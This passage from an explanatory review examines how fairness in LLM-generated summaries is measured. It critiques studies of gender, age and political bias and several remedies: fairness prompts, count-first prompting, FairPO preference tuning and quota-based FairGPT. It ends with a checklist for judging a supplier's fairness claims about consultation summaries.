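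Shuffling the order doesn't remove differences in what the groups write. Some of these differences are hard to remove because researchers can't always alter the sources. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, had three models summarise the medical studies behind 44 systematic reviews, of which 14 concerned adults, 15 children and 15 older people. The summaries retained the least information about age when the patients were adults. The researchers had to use real studies because they wanted to see how models handle real medical evidence.

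The three sets of reviews were almost the same size, so size doesn't explain the result. But the reviews covered different studies in fields ranging from dental health to frailty, and researchers may mention age less prominently when their patients are ordinary adults. The result is useful to people who rely on such summaries, but it can't show that the models treated age groups differently when everything else was equal.

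Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, show how misleading unaltered sources can be. In a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 62% of the gendered words were male. Articles that mentioned men more often were more likely to be about sport, and those that mentioned women more often were more likely to be about family. The researchers built simple summarisers whose biases they knew in advance and scored them on how far the gender balance of their summaries departed from a standard, with a higher score meaning more apparent bias.

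| Summariser | Score against an equal split | Score against the source's own split |
|---|---|---|
| Picks three sentences at random | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Picks more sentences from sports articles and fewer from family ones | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Favours men in sports articles and women in family ones | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The only summariser that deliberately selects by gender looks the fairest when summaries are compared with an equal split of men and women. Comparing them with the source's own split corrects the random summariser's score, but the summariser that writes more about sport still looks the most biased, even though it ignores gender. Its summaries contain more men because the longer ones are about sport.

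To avoid this problem, Steen and Markert made copies of 683 news articles that differed only in the people's gender. They changed first names, pronouns and titles, making half of the people in each copy male and half female, and assigned the genders at random in 20 ways. The same executive is a man in some copies and a woman in others, with the same job and the same place in the article. If a summariser mentions the executive more often as a man, nothing else in the story can explain the difference.

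The researchers tested seven models, including three sizes of Llama 2, and found almost no difference in how likely summaries were to mention men and women. The odds differed by at most 4%. The score for this difference can't go below zero, so chance alone would raise it slightly, and the true differences may be even smaller. The test could detect a bias, because the odds differed by 71% when the researchers told a Llama 2 model to focus on women.

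The researchers found a strong bias in what the models made up. Between 81% and 94% of the invented people whose gender they could identify were men. Often a model replaced a name the researchers had put in the article with a real one from the article's period, such as Mikhail Gorbachev's. One version of BART also called appointees the "first woman" or "first female" in their posts 23 times, but used the equivalent phrase for a man only once. A measure that counts only the source content kept in a summary would miss both problems.

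Most models also treated stereotypically Black and white names alike. The exception was the same version of BART, where the odds that a summary mentioned a person were 17% higher for people with Black-associated names (95% confidence interval: 8% to 29%).

These results don't show that models are free of gender bias when they summarise opinions. Steen and Markert changed who each article mentions, not who wrote it, and each summary covered a single article. They warn that biases might appear in harder tasks, such as combining many documents. The models they tested are also several years old.

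Their method would work well for consultations, where people often mention who they are. An auditor could take real comments about Mill Street and change only the opening, so that the same point comes from "a wheelchair user" in one copy and "a cyclist" in another. If the summaries included the point less often when it came from a wheelchair user, the models would be responding to the group itself. If the change made no difference but summaries of real consultations still underrepresented wheelchair users, the auditor would check whether the cause was how few of them commented, how rare their concerns were or how they wrote.

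Supporters and opponents are harder to swap, because changing the side changes the content. Instead, the auditor can write pairs of opposing comments with the same length, subject and level of detail. For example, one comment could say that closing the street would make the walk to school safer, and the other that it would make the walk more dangerous. If summaries of many such pairs, in shuffled order and with equal numbers on each side, kept favouring supporters, the most likely explanation would be the side they were on.

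## Judging claims that a method makes summaries fairer

Researchers usually support a remedy by comparing fairness scores before and after applying it. But the same things that make a neutral summariser look biased, such as short summaries or a measure that pulls measured shares towards half, can also make a useless remedy look effective. Published remedies range from adding one sentence to the prompt to retraining the model, and several improved a score without clearly improving the summaries.

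### Telling the model the right proportions

Besides changing the temperature and length, Zhang and colleagues added a fairness instruction to the prompt. They told GPT-3.5 what percentage of the Claritin tweets men and women had each written, and asked it to give men's tweets a share of the summary's length equal to their share of the tweets. They also tested the instruction on Yelp reviews and election tweets, again scoring by word matching.

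| Source | BUR | UER | SOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin tweets | 51.11 → 47.48 | 7.53 → 7.18 | 0.17 → 0.98 |
| Yelp reviews | 21.80 → 21.73 | 3.01 → 2.98 | 1.25 → 1.27 |
| Election tweets | 72.67 → 67.04 | 5.00 → 4.35 | 0.54 → 1.03 |

The number of failing summaries fell by 49 out of 1,350 on Claritin, 76 out of 1,350 on the election tweets, and one out of 1,500 on Yelp.

The rise in SOF on Claritin is small but important. The two genders' average shortfalls had been almost equal, at about 7.7 and 7.4 percentage points, but became 8.2 and 6.2. One gender's shortfall fell by more than a point, while the other's rose by about half a point or more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the higher SOF indicates a bias towards one gender, but someone who read only the BUR would conclude that the instruction had helped everyone.

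It is also unclear how the instruction could have worked. The tweets carried no gender labels, so the prompt could state that men wrote 20% of them without identifying which ones. The model could have inferred gender from the content, but then the instruction should have helped at least as much on Yelp, where it is easy to tell whether a review is positive. Giving the wrong percentages in the prompt would be a good test. If BUR fell just as much, the improvement would have come from some side effect of the longer prompt, such as a change in vocabulary.

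A summary can score as fairer even though it leaves out a relevant complaint, as in an example that Zhang and colleagues present as a success. Women wrote most of the tweets in it, and one of them had taken Claritin, aspirin and a whole bag of cough drops and still felt terrible. Without the instruction, GPT-3.5 described the reviews as mixed and mentioned negative side effects, a loose description of her complaint. With the instruction, it left out the complaint entirely and concluded that Claritin is effective. The two summaries are almost the same length (44 and 47 words), and the first is unfair by the measure while the second is fair.

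Annotators who rated 20 summaries gave them a lower average coherence score when the instruction was used (3.80 out of 5) than when it wasn't (4.30). Readability and factual errors hardly changed.

The instruction did worse on Llama 2 13B. BUR fell slightly on Claritin, from 47.0% to 45.3%, but rose from 21.8% to 23.1% on Yelp and from 60.1% to 68.4% on the election tweets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model followed instructions poorly, because some of its summaries contained the question or a promise to be fairer. Word matching would still score the ordinary words in such a promise.

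### Counting opinions before summarising

A fairness instruction of this kind also requires someone to know the right proportions, and officials with a fresh pile of consultation responses usually don't. *REFER* tests prompts that have the model count for itself. The idea comes from psychological research in which people reasoned better about counts, such as eight in ten, than about probabilities. The prompt asks the model to determine how many of the reviews are positive and how many are negative, and then to write a "balanced summary" that reflects those frequencies. (The wording is awkward for an uneven source, since "balanced" could also mean half and half.)

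The researchers tried this prompt alone, with one added instruction (to be fair, to act as an unbiased person, or to think step by step), and with a team of four AI agents that write, count, check and edit. Three GPT models and two sizes of Llama 3.1 summarised 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. In each collection, 300 sets were split evenly, 300 were split 75/25 and 300 were split 25/75.

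On reviews, asking only for a count raised BUR by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points for four of the five models. Adding the count to step-by-step instructions lowered BUR by 0.8 to 3.7 points for four of the five. The exception was the smaller Llama model, which skipped the counting in the one example the study prints.

On the political tweets, BUR was almost exactly 66.67% for nearly every model and prompt, which matches the share of sets that were uneven (600 of 900). The likely cause is the softmax that the study used with BARTScore. If it assigns about half of every summary to each side, every even set passes and every uneven set fails. The SOF scores fit this explanation closely. A measure that always returned half and half would give 0 for even sets and 0.125 for uneven ones, and the published values are about 0.01 and 0.12 to 0.13. These scores depend on the source mix and very little on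 the summaries, so they can't show whether counting helped.

A more informative measure in the study uses a classifier to label each statement in the summary by side. The score is the gap between a side's share of the statements and its share of the source. The table gives this gap in percentage points for the step-by-step prompt, first without counting and then with it.

| Source | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B |
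|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 75% positive | 16 → 13 | 13 → 12 |
| Reviews, evenly split | 35 → 30 | 29 → 30 |
| Reviews, 75% negative | 54 → 51 | 42 → 46 |
| Tweets, 75% pro-Democratic | 14 → 14 | 14 → 11 |
| Tweets, evenly split | 36 → 37 | 39 → 35 |
| Tweets, 75% pro-Republican | 59 → 61 | 62 → 57 |

Counting helped GPT-3.5 Turbo on reviews but not on tweets. It helped Llama on tweets, but on reviews it widened the gap where complaints dominated. Averaging over all sources would hide these differences.

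The remaining gaps are much larger than the changes. When 75% of the source is pro-Republican, a 62-point gap is possible only if the summaries overrepresent the Democratic side. If they also do so for the other two mixes, about 87% to 89% of the statements in Llama's summaries counted as pro-Democratic, whether Democrats had written a quarter, half or three quarters of the tweets. Counting lowered this to between 82% and 86%. Either the summaries barely responded to the source mix or the classifier labelled most bland statements pro-Democratic, and either would be a bigger problem than the choice of prompt.

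When a method involves counting, the sentence that reports the count can also change the score. In the printed example, Llama 3.1 70B began by saying that four of the eight reviews were positive and four were negative. The scoring method would split this into one positive and one negative statement, which moves the measured balance towards half regardless of what else the summary includes. The sentence is still useful to readers, so an auditor should score the summary with and without it, and check separately that the count is right.

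### Training a model on fairer summaries

Prompting depends on the model following the prompt. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) instead introduces FairPO, which changes the model through preference tuning. In preference tuning, a model learns from pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

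To make a pair, the model first summarises a set of documents, and a program identifies which groups the summary covers best and worst. The model then writes two more summaries, one with a random 10% of the best-covered group's documents removed and the other with a random 10% of the worst-covered group's documents removed. Of the three summaries, the one with the best Equal Coverage score becomes the preferred example and the one with the worst score becomes the rejected one.

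This targets imbalance within a single summary. To reduce a lean that persists across many summaries, FairPO also gives some examples more weight than others. For a preferred summary and a particular group, the weight is

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + (O/U)^{c}}$$

where $O$ is how much recent training summaries overcovered the group, $U$ is how much they undercovered it, and $c$ is positive if this summary overcovers the group and negative if it undercovers it. Suppose recent summaries have overcovered negative reviews twice as strongly as they have undercovered them, so $O/U$ is 2. A preferred summary that overcovers them again, with $c = 1$, gets a weight of 0.67, while one that undercovers them, with $c = -1$, gets 1.33. The program averages the weights over all the groups, and for rejected summaries it inverts the ratio.

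The researchers trained three small models on Amazon reviews and two sets of tweets, then tested them on new documents from the same collections. The scores below are averages over the three collections, and a lower score means fairer summaries.

| Model | Equal Coverage | Coverage Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.013 → 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.051 → 0.040 | 0.016 → 0.004 |
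| Gemma 2 9B | 0.051 → 0.042 | 0.014 → 0.005 |

Coverage Parity fell by 62% to 73%, and Equal Coverage by only 12% to 21%. The tuned models favoured the same groups less consistently, but their individual summaries were still nearly as lopsided as before. Some of this may be unavoidable in a 50-word summary. On Amazon reviews, the tuned models' Equal Coverage was 0.062 to 0.069, close to the 0.062 for random sentences.

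The main weakness of the evaluation is that the same kind of coverage score was used both to pick the training examples and to grade the results. The test documents were new, so the models hadn't memorised the answers, but a model could still learn to exploit the entailment model behind the score, for instance by writing statements vague enough for reviews on both sides to support. Rescoring the summaries with a different entailment model would be an easy way to check for this.

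Li and colleagues ran two checks that don't use the coverage score. In one, people compared summaries of Amazon reviews from FairPO with summaries from a model trained on the same kind of Equal Coverage scores, using the standard method that FairPO modifies. They judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 of 30 pairs and the other model's fairer in nine. Li and colleagues report this difference as significant at the 5% level, but a two-sided sign test on the 27 decided pairs gives a p-value of 0.12. Both models had been tuned, so the comparison can't show whether people found the tuned models fairer than the originals. The raters also had much the same instructions as in the earlier test of Equal Coverage, so they too were judging fairness by coverage.

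In the other check, a language model judged the quality of summaries from before and after tuning. For all three models, it preferred FairPO's summaries somewhat more often than the originals on fluency, relevance and factuality.

The study also tested a fairness prompt based on Zhang and colleagues' method, and the result is a good reason to always measure quality. The prompt halved Gemma 2's Coverage Parity from 0.014 to 0.007, a clear improvement by that score. But when the judge compared summaries for relevance, the original summaries' win rate was 51 percentage points higher. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had found only a modest loss of coherence with GPT-3.5, so the loss of quality from a fairness prompt seems to depend heavily on the model.

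### Rules that guarantee the score

A quota can produce a perfect fairness score without any training. *Fair Summarization* (Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal, 2024) describes FairGPT, a system that copies tweets instead of rephrasing them. It uses the tweets from the position-bias experiment, which are in three varieties of English, and takes two groups at a time.

GPT-3.5 receives the tweets labelled by group, with a prompt to choose three from each group. Because the model sometimes copies only part of a tweet, a program matches each choice to the original. If a match is too poor or the groups are not equally represented in the selection, the process starts again. Over 75 summaries, the process took an average of 1.6 repetitions and never more than ten.

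To calculate the fairness score, divide the difference between the two groups' tweet counts by the total number of tweets, then subtract the result from one. A three-three split scores 1, and a four-two split scores 0.67. FairGPT scores 1.000 because it rejects any summary that scores lower, so its score is not evidence that GPT-3.5 became fairer.

Among the comparison methods, GPT-3.5 without a quota scored 0.698, which Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues take as room for improvement. But drawing six tweets at random from two groups of 30 gives an expected score of 0.704, so the model was about as balanced as a random selection. Their own random baseline scored 0.732. Random selection with a quota scored 1.000, the same as FairGPT.

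They also averaged fairness with quality, using five different quality measures. Randomly chosen tweets with a quota scored higher than GPT-3.5 without one on four of the five combined scores, even though GPT-3.5 did at least as well on every underlying quality measure. Because a quota can guarantee the fairness half of the combined score, the average mostly reflects whether a method has a quota. The separate quality scores are a better guide to how much quality is lost by adding a quota, and they suggest that the loss was small. FairGPT was slightly worse than GPT-3.5 without a quota on four measures and better on the fifth.

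A quota is still a reasonable choice if each group must be visible, but it requires reliable group labels and meets only the fairness standard it was designed for. A quota of tweets also doesn't guarantee that a group's views are well represented, since three tweets from the group may all miss its main complaint.

Fixing the content in advance can also guarantee consistency between models. Aghaebe and colleagues use a method that settles each disagreement between film critics before a model writes the summary, and they report that it works stably across models of different sizes. Much of this stability is expected, because every model receives the same verdicts. It is useful to someone who has to change models, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts represent the critics who lost the vote.

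### Fairness claims without a test of group shares

Marozzo and Iannicelli describe GPT-5's summaries of their proportional samples as balanced. They matched the samples to the full collection in sentiment, topic and emotion. With 20 opinions, samples from their three selection methods matched the full collection's topics better (0.65 to 0.68) than random samples did (0.57). Their summaries were also more similar to GPT-5's summary of the full collection (0.85 to 0.87) than summaries of random samples were (0.77).

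Neither result shows that minority views got their share. If GPT-5 exaggerated the majority view in its summary of the full collection, a summary of the sample could score well by exaggerating it too. The selected samples were also about 30% to 35% longer than the random ones, because the methods tend to pick longer opinions. Some of their advantage may come from the extra text. When the researchers matched only sentiment, the topic score was 0.56, no better than random selection, so the gains in topic coverage seem to come from choosing opinions by topic. The researchers did not measure the balance between happy and unhappy customers.

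The method cuts the input by about 97.5%, but a fair test of its balance would compare the share of complaints in the two GPT-5 summaries with the share in the full collection.

In contrast, the strength of the news study by Huang and colleagues is its five measures of fairness. The study tested four prompts: an instruction to be fair, a fair persona, step-by-step guidelines, and a list of the publishers' political leanings. It also had the largest model in each family choose among the family's summaries. The prompts' effects depended heavily on the model. None of the methods reliably made the summary's tone towards the people and organisations in the news match that of the sources. A summary can thus give each side its proper share of space and still make a politician sound better or worse than the articles did.

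Using many measures also makes a false positive more likely. Four prompts, 13 models and five measures make 260 comparisons. If no prompt had any effect, about 13 of those comparisons would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

### A checklist for the next claim

Suppose a supplier tells a council that a new prompt cuts the failure rate of its consultation summaries from 50% to 44%. On 100 topics, that could mean that 16 summaries went from failing to passing and ten went the other way. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.33, so the council couldn't rule out chance. Before accepting the claim, it could ask for a test that meets these conditions:

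- The old and new prompts produce summaries with the same number of content units, and the supplier also reports scores that exclude any sentence giving only counts.
- Both prompts summarise the same sources, with each group in the majority in some and in the minority in others. The supplier reports each mix separately.
- Each prompt summarises every source several times, with the responses in a new order each time. Comparing two batches from the old prompt shows how far the score moves when nothing has changed.
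- A second measure, which played no part in designing or training the method, also improves. Someone has first tried that measure on hand-composed summaries whose correct scores they know.
- The comparison includes a neutral baseline of the same length and a sham version of the remedy, such as a prompt with the wrong percentages. If the method enforces a quota, the baseline should use the same quota.
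- Someone reads 20 or 30 pairs of summaries beside the responses and lists every point that appears only in the old version, along with who made it. If the new summary says that wheelchair users commented but no longer mentions the missing dropped kerb, their measured share may have gone up while the council has lost the one thing they wanted it to know.
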